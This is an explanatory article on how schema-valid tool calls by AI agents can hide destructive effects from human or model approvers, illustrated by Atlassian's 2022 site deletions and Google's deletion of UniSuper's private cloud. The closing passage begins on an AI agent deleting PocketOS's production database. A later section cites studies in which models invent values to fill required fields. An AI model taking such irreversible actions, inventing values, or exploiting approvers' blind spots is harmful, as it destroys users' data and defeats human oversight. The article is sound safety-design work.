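# Harmful effects hidden inside well-formed typed tool calls with opaque arguments

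## What an approver sees when an agent proposes a structured call

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can take actions such as searching a mailbox, changing a file or deleting a database. It does much of this through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names one operation and supplies named arguments, and another program carries it out. Some operations do irreversible damage, so agents commonly first ask an approver, who may be a person or an automated reviewer, to allow or refuse the call. This safeguard depends on the approver being able to tell from the call what will happen, which is not always possible even when the call is formally valid.

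The *Tools* specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software, describes a typical division of work between two programs, a server and a client. The server offers the tools and runs them. The client, which is the program around the model, fetches the list of tools, passes the model's chosen call to the server and brings back the result. For each tool, the server publishes a tool definition containing a name, a description and an input schema, which is a set of machine-readable rules for the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The programs exchange all of this as JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields inside curly brackets.

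Here is an invented tool definition, for a service that stores a company's files and databases:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_resource",
  "description": "Delete a resource.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "options": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "grace_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 30 },
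          "cascade": { "type": "boolean" }
        },
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "required": ["id", "options"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

And here is a call to it:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_resource",
  "arguments": {
    "id": "7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135",
    "options": {}
  }
}
```

That is the whole call, apart from an envelope with a request number that doesn't change the effect. The long string is a UUID, a 128-bit identifier that software generates to be unique. The options object is empty. An approver can tell from this that something will be removed, but can tell very little else.

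The approver can be a person or another language model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which a second model receives the user's task, the session history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects, then answers with allow or block, a confidence level and a short reason. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't include such a report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing only the next step. In that paper's study, participants who were shown the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests.

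### What validation establishes

Before the call runs, a validator can check it against the tool definition. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), which presents a method for improving models' tool calling, uses a rule-based validator to check that the named function exists in the set of tools, that the argument names match the defined ones and include every required argument, and that each value has the defined type. JSON Schema, the language of the protocol's input schemas, can also restrict values to a fixed list, a range, a length or a pattern.

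The invented call passes every validation check because the tool exists, both required fields are there, the identifier is a string, and the options object contains no forbidden field. If the agent had written "none" for the number of grace days, the validator would have rejected the call.

A structured tool call avoids some of the difficulty of reviewing a shell command, the older way for a program to act on a computer. A shell command is a single line of text that mixes the program, its settings, its targets and instructions to the shell itself. A reviewer has to work out what the quotation marks enclose, which variables the shell will expand and whether a semicolon starts a second command. A tool call has no shell quoting to decode. The operations come from a fixed list, so an administrator can leave out the dangerous ones, and each argument has its own field, where a rule can test it.

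*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that arguments should be typed, bounded, reduced to one standard form and checked before execution. In its examples, an email tool distinguishes a draft from a sent message and an internal recipient from an external one, and a database tool distinguishes read-only access from access to sensitive columns. With fields like these, an organisation can let every draft through and stop every external message for a person to review, whereas applying the same rule to free text would involve guesswork.

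A call can satisfy its schema and still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that scores models' tool calls, to compare models' native output with output that software had forced to fit the schema. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and forcing the format changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it raised the share of valid output by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5. A stronger model will choose the right call more often, but not because of the schema. An approver also has no answer key to check the call against, as the benchmark does.

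### Why a stricter validator would not help

Stricter validation does not remove the limit, which is part of how validation is defined. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard, forbids a validation keyword to accept or reject an input because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input itself. Equal inputs must get equal results. A program may also consult outside data, but that is outside the draft's scope. The rule is reasonable, since a validator that looks nothing up is fast and simple and needs no access to the systems it protects. But it also means that the validator returns the same result on the invented call whether the UUID belongs to an empty test folder or to the customer database.

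A server can check more than its schema covers. The Model Context Protocol separates errors for tools that do not exist from errors for values that fail the server's own checks, such as a departure date in the past. It also advises servers to return an error for an identifier they do not recognise, which catches a mistyped identifier but not a genuine one that belongs to the wrong thing.

The web has the same difficulty with POST, a much older kind of request that may place an order or only run a search. According to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, one can't readily tell that a given POST is a safe query without specific knowledge of the resource and the server. The draft proposes a separate request method, QUERY, for safe queries.

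What the approver needs to know can be put as a formula:

**effect = f(name, arguments completed by defaults, current server state, server code)**

The approver sees the tool's name and the arguments the agent supplied. The same call, character for character, could act on a scratch folder or on the customer database, depending on what an identifier in the arguments points to. An approver who judges by the call alone must give the same answer in both cases, and so will either approve the harmful call or refuse the harmless one. Reading the call more carefully does not help, because the call does not show what the identifier points to. The approver has to look up the identifier, read the server's documentation or ask a colleague, and nothing in a well-formed call prompts anyone to do that.

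The server state in the formula is the state when the call runs, which may be minutes or hours after the approval. A folder that was empty when the approver looked may contain files by then.

### Four ways an effect stays hidden

Each input to the formula can keep the approver from seeing what a call will do. The approver may not know what an argument refers to, a default may apply without being shown, the content may be too long to read, or the server may do something undisclosed. A well-known incident illustrates each problem. Only one of the four, the loss of PocketOS's data at the hosting company Railway in 2026, involved an AI agent, but the causes of the other three are well documented and the approver's problem was the same.

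The identifier in the invented call is opaque. The server can use it to find a resource, but a reader can learn nothing about that resource from it. *RFC 9562*, the IETF standard for UUIDs, warns that people cannot check a UUID by glancing at it, and that software must not assume a slight alteration, made to redirect the reference to another object, will be easy to spot.

Designers make identifiers opaque on purpose. *ExportingNamingPolicies*, a page on the wiki of W3C, the web's main standards body, treats it as a general principle of web architecture that clients should not read meaning into an address. A server may return an image from an address that ends in ".html". The Model Context Protocol also gives a security reason, which is that visible structure in an identifier encourages people to parse or guess it.

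According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the latest revision, from July, removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle. The model passes this opaque string back as an ordinary argument. In the specification's example, the handle `bsk_a1b2c3` identifies a shopping basket. An approver who sees a call to add an item to that basket cannot tell from the call what is already in it.

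Friendlier names would help approvers only to a limited extent. If clients aren't supposed to infer anything from an identifier, one that begins with "test" doesn't establish that the database is still used for testing. It may have gone into production a year ago. In Atlassian's 2022 outage, a deletion passed review even though it contained the wrong identifiers.

Suppose the server in the example has silent defaults: it treats a missing number of grace days as zero and a missing cascade setting as true. A grace period would have made this a soft delete, which the owner can undo for a set time before the server destroys the data. A cascade automatically deletes whatever depends on the resource. Given an empty options object, the server therefore destroys the resource and everything that depends on it immediately, although neither of the effective values (the ones the server uses) appears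 in the call.

A schema can declare a default for a field, but the validator's output doesn't show it when the caller leaves the field out, which is when the default would matter. The official guide, JSON Schema's *Annotations*, explains that validation does not use the declared value to fill in a missing one. Dusseault and colleagues forbid keywords to modify the input at all. They class the default as an annotation, a remark that can attach only to a field that exists, so the validator has no field to attach it to when the caller omits one.

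The tests in a code repository of the programming language Go include a schema that requires a string of at least four characters but declares "bad", which has three, as the default. An input that omits the string must still pass validation. Validation also cannot establish whether the server uses the declared default. In the case of Google Cloud and the Australian pension fund UniSuper, the trouble began when someone left a parameter blank.

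An approver may be shown everything in a call and still be unable to take it in because it is too long. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, with two string arguments, a region and a query. The region is a word or two, but the query is SQL code that can run to hundreds of lines. Such a tool loses most of the advantage that typed calls have over shell commands, because its typed query field contains free text. A schema can limit the length of that text but can't ensure that a person will understand it.

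Encoded data is worse. JSON Schema has keywords for documents packed inside a string, but Dusseault and colleagues class those as annotations too, so a validator can accept the string without examining the document. The people who signed the transaction behind the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit were shown a payload of this sort that they could not read.

**Undisclosed server behaviour.** The last input is the server's code, which determines what the server does on receiving the call, whether or not the name and arguments reveal it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists "implementation drift" among the risks, where the code has changed and no longer matches the declared schema. It recommends recording each tool's version and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its schema, and reviewing the policy whenever something changes. However, the schema's hash stays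 the same if only the code changes.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol and had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. That figure overstates the danger for an approver, since the most common fault was a description that exaggerated what the tool could do. Side effects missing from the description made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools, about one in forty of the whole collection. But another 2,170 tools had no description to compare.

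One tool's description said it converted a PDF on the user's own machine, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another tool was described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. A third submitted orders to a trading exchange, and its description said a confirmation prompt would require the user's explicit approval, but the code submitted the order with no prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that none of this requires an attacker, since stale documentation and changing features are enough.

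All three tools would still have misled an approver who could see the schema, the description and every argument. The deletion at Railway is a similar case, because the operation's name did not indicate how much it would destroy.

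## Atlassian, 2022: a reviewed deletion call with the wrong identifiers

Atlassian is an Australian software company whose products include the work tracker Jira and the shared-document editor Confluence. In April 2022 its engineers ran a script to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites, and the script deleted the sites instead. Atlassian's staff had reviewed the script, and no AI agent took part. The script sent well-formed requests to an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the API worked as designed.

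Atlassian uses "site" to mean the container for all the products that one customer licenses. It had built the functions of the Insight – Asset Management app into Jira Service Management in 2021, so it needed to delete the obsolete standalone version. According to its post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), one team requested the deletion and another ran it, but the handover included the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app on those sites. The API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the corresponding app or site without warning which it would delete.

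The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. At the time, TechRadar (2022) dated the start to 4 April and counted about 400 customers. TechTarget's *IT pros lambaste Atlassian communication amid cloud outage* traces the earlier date to the first public account by Sri Viswanath, Atlassian's chief technology officer. The later review corrected both the date and the customer count.

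The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian had backups and said that customers lost at most five minutes of data. Recovery was slow because engineers had to return hundreds of customers to databases that other customers were still using. At first, they replaced each deleted site with a new one that had a new identifier, then had to correct every record of the old identifier in other systems. That method had about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks. Reusing the old identifiers removed over half of the steps.

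The deletion also destroyed site addresses and administrators' contact details. Customers could not file a support ticket in the normal way because the form required a valid site address. Without the contact details, Atlassian didn't know whom to write to. Nobody had asked to delete the contact records, but the deletion cascaded to them because they belonged to the sites.

### Why every check passed

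Atlassian put the script through peer review, a test environment and a trial on real customers, with monitoring running throughout.

The peer reviewers focused on which endpoint (the address of an operation within an API) the script called and how it called it. Both were correct, and would have been the same in a run with the right identifiers. The reviewers did not check whether the identifiers belonged to apps or to sites. Every identifier on the list had the same error, so looking up any one of them would have exposed it.

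The test in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, could not have found the error either, because the identifiers did not exist there. It could show that the script ran, but not what the identifiers referred to in real customers' data.

A production run on 30 sites then removed the app without side effects. But the engineers had collected those 30 identifiers before the miscommunication, so they were genuine app identifiers. The run was good evidence that the code worked, but it didn't test the next list of identifiers. It may even have done harm, since people tend to stop checking once something has worked in production.

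Monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket at 07:46, eight minutes into the run. The script worked through its list in order, so at a steady pace it would have deleted about 300 sites by then, with nearly 600 left. Atlassian's staff did not connect the ticket with the script until 08:53.

Viswanath at first blamed a "faulty script", among other things. In a community thread about the outage opened by Stephen Deasy (2022), Atlassian's head of engineering, a customer named Shane Doerksen rejected that phrase. He wrote that the script had run exactly as instructed, and that the real faults were that someone gave it the wrong instructions and nobody else verified the action first. Scott Farquhar, then one of Atlassian's two chief executives, replied that Doerksen had identified the problems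 correctly. Doerksen's description is more useful for designing an approval step, because a better-tested script would have deleted the same 883 sites.

### The choice between marking and destroying

Viswanath said the script ran with both "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". According to Viswanath's account, which TechRadar quotes, the script had two modes. The everyday one, "mark for deletion", leaves the data recoverable, while "permanently delete" is for cases where compliance rules require the data to be gone. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* carries the same explanation.

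Either error alone would probably have caused only minor trouble. If the mode had been right, the wrong identifiers would have marked 883 sites for deletion, and Atlassian could have unmarked them. The wrong mode with the right identifiers would have permanently removed an app that Atlassian was retiring anyway. In its later review, Atlassian lists the communication gap and the missing warning as the two problems. It leaves out the mode, although its main remedy, soft deletion everywhere, addresses the mode.

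Anyone can understand the mode, "permanently delete", without looking it up, unlike the identifier. But how alarming the mode is depends on the target, and permanently deleting an obsolete app is unremarkable. A reviewer who believed that the list contained apps had little reason to object.

### Putting the type into the call

The underlying fault is one of reference: the string was valid and picked out a real object, but not the object that the people involved had in mind. An invented tool call with the same weakness looks like this:

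```json
{
  "name": "delete",
  "arguments": {
    "id": "7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135",
    "mode": "permanent"
  }
}
```

A schema that requires a string accepts a site's identifier in place of an app's. A schema that requires a UUID does too, if sites and apps both have UUIDs. The IETF standard lets a reader decode a UUID's version and, in some versions, its creation time, but neither would show whether the UUID identifies a site or an app.

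Designers can add the missing information in several ways. The simplest is to give each kind of object its own parameter:

```json
{
  "name": "delete",
  "arguments": {
    "app_id": "7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135",
    "mode": "permanent"
  }
}
```

The new parameter name lets an approver read what the caller intends to delete. The team that ran Atlassian's script thought it was removing apps, so it would have supplied the site identifiers as `app_id`. A server that looked for those identifiers only among its apps would have found no match for any of the 883. A server that searched everything it holds would still have deleted the sites, despite the new name.

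Separate parameters or operations also fail when the caller picks the wrong one. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* describes such a failure in Microsoft's Azure DevOps service in May 2023. Engineers were replacing an old code library, which required changing many API calls to their new equivalents, and they replaced a call that deleted a database with one that deleted the server hosting it. When a job meant to delete old database snapshots ran, it deleted the server along with its 17 production databases. The service was down for over ten hours, though no data was permanently lost. Microsoft's internal run hadn't revealed the error because the faulty line only ran where there was a snapshot old enough to delete. A reviewer could have seen the error, since the two operations had different names, but it was one line in a very long list of mechanical edits.

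Another approach puts the type inside the identifier:

```json
{
  "name": "delete",
  "arguments": {
    "id": "app_7f3c9a521e084b6d9c47d20b8e6fa135",
    "mode": "permanent"
  }
}
```

The payments company Stripe has put type prefixes on its identifiers since 2012. In *Choosing your ID type*, Paul Asjes describes debugging a customer's code in which an account field contained a value beginning with `cus_`, the prefix for a customer, instead of `acct_`, the prefix for an account. This was very nearly the same error as Atlassian's, but the prefix made it visible at a glance. If Stripe had used UUIDs, Asjes writes, someone would have had to look the value up to learn what kind of object it was.

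A prefix also lets a validator tell types apart without consulting the server, which the first section's validator could not do with a bare UUID. Paddle, another payments company, publishes a pattern for each type of object, so an address ID must match `add_` followed by 26 lowercase letters or digits. If the input schema includes such a pattern, an ordinary validator can refuse an identifier of the wrong type before the call leaves the client. The usual objection to reading meaning into identifiers is weaker here, because the issuer documents the prefix as part of the format and an object's type, such as app or site, is much more stable than its use.

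The prefix prevents a mistaken deletion only if a person or a stricter schema rejects identifiers of the wrong type. Stripe's `payment_method` parameter accepts three kinds of object to support older integrations, and Stripe uses the prefix to decide which table to search. A deletion API built that way would look up a `site_` identifier in the table of sites and delete that site.

Prefixes can also get lost. Atlassian's *Understanding ARIs in Teamwork Graph* (2026) documents the Atlassian Resource Identifier, a typed format that includes the product, the site, the object type and the object's number. A Jira issue's identifier, for instance, ends in `issue/8843576`. Atlassian's *How to get rule scope ARIs* gives the typed form for a site as `ari:cloud:jira::site/` followed by the site's identifier. But a developer in the forum thread *Forge Site Id Documentation* points out that the same identifier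 often appears in event data without its prefix. If someone copies the bare version into a list, nothing in the entry marks it as a site. An issue's typed identifier also contains the site's UUID in the middle, as its longest and most conspicuous part.

The remaining design has the caller state the type it expects, in a field of its own, and has the server compare that with the object it finds:

```json
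{
  "name": "delete",
  "arguments": {
    "id": "7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135",
    "expected_type": "app",
    "mode": "permanent"
  }
}
```

This works with identifiers already in use, which are hard to rename. JSON:API's *Latest Specification (v1.1)*, a set of conventions for exchanging data over the web, has a similar rule. Each resource carries both a type and an identifier, and if a request to create or update a resource has a type that does not fit the address it was sent to, the server must refuse it with a "409 Conflict" error. The convention is weaker for deletion, because the request in the specification's example, `DELETE /photos/1`, has no body and the type appears only in the address.

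Asjes argues against a separate type field because it complicates the API and a prefix can hold the same information. That is probably right for retrieving a payment, but the redundancy is useful for a permanent deletion because the server can refuse the call if the type field and the prefix disagree.

The server has to check the type field, though. A contributor to Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, reported under the username benstallings that Drupal's implementation of JSON:API required the field but never compared it with the request's address. A request to create an article succeeded with the type set to "not-a-real-resource-type". In a deletion tool, an unchecked type field would be worse than none, because an approver would see "app" and be falsely reassured.

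The two statements must also come from different sources. If an agent looks up the identifier, learns that it belongs to a site and then enters "site" as the expected type, the statements agree and the check passes. The check can reveal the mismatch only if the agent takes the expected type from the task ("remove the old app").

Some systems combine typed identifiers with a check on the server. In the API of GitLab, a code-hosting company, an identifier looks like `gid://gitlab/Project/123`, and GitLab's *Backend GraphQL API guide* recommends declaring each argument so that it accepts only one type of object. The guide notes that developers may widen the declaration to accept more types, which lets some ambiguity back in. Atlassian now does something similar for certain lookups. Its *Direct object querying* (2026) requires an identifier of the type that the query names.

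Strict identifier checks inconvenience honest callers. In *Unable to query Jira GraphQL*, De Palézieux (2023) asked Atlassian's forum why the server had rejected "17923", an issue number he had copied from another Atlassian API, as an invalid resource identifier. The refusal was annoying for someone who only wanted to read an issue, but the same refusal would have prevented the deletion of the 883 sites.

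None of these designs catches an identifier that has the right type but refers to the wrong site. If Atlassian had meant to delete one customer's abandoned site and someone had pasted in the identifier of a hospital's live one, the parameter name (`site_id`), the prefix (`site_`) and the expected type ("site") would all have been correct. An approver could catch the mistake only by seeing which site the identifier refers to, and showing the site's name and owner next to the identifier would make that visible.

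### What Atlassian changed

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. The longer-term plan in its review began with soft deletes across all systems. Any such deletion would also need a tested rollback plan and a staged rollout, starting with Atlassian's own sites.

Staged rollout seems to be the most fitting of the planned remedies, but Atlassian had already run one stage, on 30 sites. Stages protect against a bad list only if each one uses part of the same list and somebody checks the result before the next begins. The 883 sites included some of Atlassian's own. If the script had deleted one of those first and then paused, the engineers would have seen a whole site disappear when they expected to lose only an app.

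Less prominently, under the plan, the team in charge of customers' sites would also verify that deletion can happen only after deactivation. This rule checks the target's state, so it can catch errors that the type checks miss. The server would refuse to delete an active site even when the caller has named the right type, unless the same script also deactivates sites.

Atlassian named the lack of a warning that distinguishes a site from an app as one of the two problems, but the actions listed in its review don't include adding one. Atlassian also promises "other safeguards in this space", which may cover it. For deletions, it promises standardised or automated review and specifies rollback plans and testing, but not a lookup of the identifiers. A reviewer following the new rules could still see only a list of bare strings.

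In August 2022 Atlassian reported that its engineers had reviewed the major delete operations, designed delayed and soft deletion for sites and products, and begun implementing these controls. It had also restricted such deletions to services that need them for business reasons, such as customer support. This reduces the number of calls to review but doesn't make the remaining calls easier to read. A new process for recovering customers' contact details would have let Atlassian reach affected customers sooner during the April incident, and the company planned recovery exercises at the scale of that incident.

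The November update described Site Delayed Deletion, a control still in development that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users could not reach the site during that time, but its administrators would be notified and could ask for it to be restored. The customers affected in April 2022 would still have lost access that morning, so the measure mainly limits damage. But it would also let the customer's own administrator review the deletion, which the original process did not, and that administrator would know whether the site was in use without having to look it up.

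## Google Cloud and UniSuper, 2023 to 2024: a parameter left blank

In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its online services for more than a week because Google staff had left one parameter blank in 2023 while setting up some of the fund's computing. No AI agent was involved. The harmful value was absent from the request, whereas at Atlassian it was present but the reviewers could not interpret it.

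UniSuper (2024) reported more than 647,000 members and A$135 billion in investments. It ran hundreds of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on Google Cloud VMware Engine, which hosts "private clouds" built with VMware's software. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), published on 24 May, Google operators deployed one of the fund's private clouds in early 2023, using an internal tool to meet special capacity requirements. They followed Google's control protocols but left one input blank. The system filled it with a fixed term of one year, a default that Google says was unknown at the time. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

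UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested the deletion. Google notifies customers before deletions they request, and what this deletion would destroy did not affect whether Google sent a warning.

Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. TechSpot dates the loss to 2 May and full restoration to 15 May, while iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports nine days offline. According to FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after 'unprecedented' outage*, everything except the retirement calculators was back by 13 May.

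### What the system deleted

Press reports often overstated the deletion. IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) appeared a day before Google's explanation and makes this error in its title. TechSpot had Google's explanation but still wrote that UniSuper had lost access to everything it kept on Google Cloud, "including backups".

The system deleted one private cloud in one region. UniSuper's other private clouds survived, as did its Google account and its backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region. Those backups, along with third-party backup software, made the recovery much faster.

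The two companies had caused some of the confusion. Their joint statement of 8 May said that Google had deleted UniSuper's "Private Cloud subscription" and that the deletion had reached both of the "two geographies" where the fund kept duplicates. Google's later account describes two zones within one region, and UniSuper has since added a note to the statement directing readers to Google's clarification. Either way, the duplication gave no protection, because both copies belonged to the private cloud that the system deleted.

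### Why reading the request would not have helped

Google's account does not show the tool's inputs, but an invented equivalent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_private_cloud",
  "arguments": {
    "customer": "example-fund",
    "zones": ["zone-a", "zone-b"],
    "nodes": 40
  }
}
```

This call is easy to read. It contains no opaque identifier, and every value in it is correct. It also creates a resource, so a policy that requires human review only for destructive operations would let it through.

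An approver could have objected only if they noticed the missing field, knew that the server fills it in, and knew what happens when the term runs out. Asking a colleague or reading the documentation would probably not have helped, since the default was unknown. A trial run would probably not have helped either, since the private cloud would have worked perfectly for a year.

The deletion happened automatically when the year ended, so there was no deletion request for an approver to refuse. The only request anyone could have reviewed was the one that created the private cloud. Google had already retired the tool in the last quarter of 2023, but the term the tool had set still applied.

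### Absent, null and empty

In JSON Schema, a field is optional unless the schema lists its name under `required`. A field "left blank" may be absent, contain `null` (JSON's explicit marker for no value), or contain an empty string. In its account, Google doesn't specify which of these the tool sent.

Suppose the invented tool has an optional field, `term_months`, and the server reads it with this line of Python:

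```python
term = args.get("term_months") or 12
```

The line is short and looks sensible, but it treats several different requests as the same one:

| The request contains | Passes a `required` check | Passes a check for an integer | Term the server uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| no `term_months` field | no | nothing to check | 12 |
| `"term_months": null` | yes | no | 12 |
| `"term_months": ""` | yes | no | 12 |
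| `"term_months": 0` | yes | yes | 12 |

The `required` check tests only whether the parameter's name is present, so the parameter also needs a type check. Even with both checks, a caller who writes 0 to mean "no fixed term" gets a one-year term.

Other software follows a different convention for blank values. PHP JSON Schema Model Generator turns schemas into PHP code. In the example in its *Default values* documentation, an absent field takes the default, while an explicit `null` stays `null`. An approver who knows one of these conventions could easily misread a call to a server that follows the other.

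Declaring a `default` in JSON Schema does not determine what happens when a parameter is left blank, because a validator does not insert the declared value. According to the official JSON Schema guide, schema writers typically use the keyword to express that a missing value means the same as the default. OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web APIs, defines the keyword this way. Microsoft's *OpenApiSchema.Default Property* describes the default as the value the receiver would assume if the caller provides none.

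Both describe what the server should do but don't make the server do it. Dusseault and colleagues note that applications mostly use the keyword to generate documentation or web forms. The PHP generator, however, does insert the default. An approver can see the value in the call if the client inserts it before asking for approval, but not if the server inserts it afterwards.

The default that takes effect may therefore exist only in server code, like the 12 in the Python line. If a developer changed it to 6, every call that omits the field would have a different effect, even though the schema and the text of the calls would stay the same.

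Published documentation often has too little detail to help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents in *SilentProbe* and found that 29.4% had no description. A reader can't learn the default value of such a parameter from the document unless the schema declares it.

A server may ignore a value even when the call includes it. Li and colleagues queried a commercial people-search service with a filter on company size. When the range was written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no filter, and reported no error. A deletion tool that dropped a filter in the same way could delete far more than the approver had agreed to.

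In their tests, a bad value produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a machine-readable rule, but the call failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule appeared only in prose.

### Defaults in current APIs

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts databases in its Relational Database Service (RDS). According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the call that deletes a database has an optional field, `DeleteAutomatedBackups`. If the caller omits it, RDS immediately and permanently deletes the automated backups but keeps manual snapshots.

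The same call has a safer rule for the final snapshot. By default, RDS takes one before deleting the database. The caller must either name that snapshot or set `SkipFinalSnapshot` to true, so a request that contains only the database's identifier is invalid. An approver can see which option the caller chose.

AWS's sample request skips the snapshot and leaves out the backup field. The sample response lists a seven-day backup retention period, so under the documented default this call would delete up to a week of backups.

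When a customer deletes a cluster of databases, RDS by default removes the backups unless the customer's backup policy has a rule for point-in-time restore, as AWS's *deleteAutomatedBackups* explains. Even an approver who had memorised the documentation would need to look up the policy. For Huawei Cloud's SQL Server databases, a customer who wants to keep the backups must make a separate API call before the deletion call, according to *Choosing Whether to Retain Automated Backups When Deleting an Instance*. Someone who reviews only the deletion call cannot tell whether the customer made the earlier call.

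Defaults can also have effects outside the system. According to Google's *Method: permissions.create*, sharing a Google Drive file with a person or group sends them an email unless the caller sets `sendNotificationEmail` to false. The owner can later withdraw the access but not the email. Google makes the effect of an ownership transfer more explicit. The transfer reduces the current owner to a writer, and the caller must include `transferOwnership`, which is "required as an acknowledgement of the side effect".

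Many tools are wrappers around APIs like these, and a wrapper can leave out the field that would override the default. Hannes, in *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, asked HashiCorp to add `DeleteAutomatedBackups` to its infrastructure tool Terraform, to avoid losing all automatic snapshots whenever a cluster was destroyed. Redwolf Sports Media, in *How to disable sending notifications when sharing Google Drive folders*, wanted to turn off the emails sent when it shared folders through the automation service Zapier. A Zapier employee replied in December 2024 that there was no option to do so and blamed a limitation of Drive's API, although Google's documentation lists the parameter. With such wrappers, an approver who knows the default can only accept it or refuse the whole call.

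### What each remedy costs

If `term_months` had been a required integer in the invented tool, the validator would have rejected the call, and someone would have had to write down a term, which a reviewer could question. The schema would also need an explicit way to ask for no end date, or callers who wanted none would have to make up a number.

Requiring a field makes calls longer and breaks existing programs that omit it. If designers require every field, an important setting is harder to find among the unimportant ones. They therefore need to know which fields are consequential and require only those. Google did not know about the default, so it could hardly have chosen to require that field.

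An AI agent may also guess a value to fill a required field. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions they could not answer from the input, such as what people thought of a post whose replies were not shown. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of trials when it could reply in prose, and in 100% when it had to fill in required fields. Ten of the thirteen models reached 100%.

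Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a value stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers, but all nine open-weight models still invented them in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman's tasks asked for descriptions, not settings for an action, and newer models may guess less. The pattern across field types is still a warning for tool designers, because fixed lists are easy to validate but give a model no way to express doubt. On support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from a fixed list in 20 of 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available.

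Keeping a field optional doesn't prevent guessing either. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of a search tool, every call from two of the models included a value the model could not have known, while five others never filled in such a value.

The better response to a missing value is to ask for it. *System 1 agents* (2026) presents a method for building fast agents that run locally, as an alternative to agents based on language models. It reports that, on 174 requests lacking a required value, these agents chose the right tool, filled in what the user had stated and reported the gap in 86.2% to 93.7% of cases. Questions take up the user's time and use computing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks, estimates that clarifying an unclear goal raises success by 15.3 percentage points, but a missing goal adds about 17,800 tokens (the units of text that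 a model processes). It also estimates that clarification does little to reduce constraint violations, which seem closer to forgetting a retention period.

An approver would also benefit from knowing where each value came from. The scoring rubric in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, distinguishes between values the agent inferred from context and values it invented or silently assumed. But its check for invented arguments exempts defaults such as true or false, and `DeleteAutomatedBackups` is that kind of field.

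The server can instead complete the request and return the effective values before it acts. For the invented call, the reply might be:

```json
{
  "supplied": {
    "customer": "example-fund",
    "zones": ["zone-a", "zone-b"],
    "nodes": 40
  },
  "filled_by_server": {
    "term_months": 12,
    "on_expiry": "delete",
    "notify_before_expiry": false
  }
}
```

An approver would need only the last three values to see the problem. This remedy can expose an undocumented default, provided that the server uses the same code to fill in the request for both review and execution. Some infrastructure tools already have previews that show computed values.

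It requires an extra request, more text to read and some rewriting on servers that mix filling in defaults with carrying out the operation. The field names also matter, because an approver who saw only `term_months: 12` might take it for a billing period. The values can also change after approval, for instance if someone edits the backup policy of an RDS cluster. The client can prevent this by sending the completed request back, so that the server runs the values the approver saw.

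Designers can also choose defaults that preserve data, such as no expiry date, retained backups or a soft delete. The approver still can't see the default, but a forgotten field is then more likely to waste money than to destroy data. Customers pay for storage they no longer need, and keeping forgotten copies of personal data may break a legal duty to erase them. Changing an existing default creates another problem, since a program that relied on RDS to remove old backups would start keeping them without any change to its calls. This approach doesn't help designers choose a default for Drive's emails.

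Google corrected the behaviour that set private clouds like UniSuper's for deletion and manually reviewed all the others for the same risk. Customers now make these deployments themselves through the ordinary interface, where, according to iTnews, a pending deletion would trigger a warning. A customer who had overlooked the term at the start could then still stop the deletion.

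## Railway and PocketOS, 2026: a deletion call whose name did not say what it would destroy

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It did this with one request to Railway, which hosted the database. The request accurately named the operation, `volumeDelete`, but did not show which environment the data belonged to, what else would be deleted with it or whether anyone could undo the deletion.

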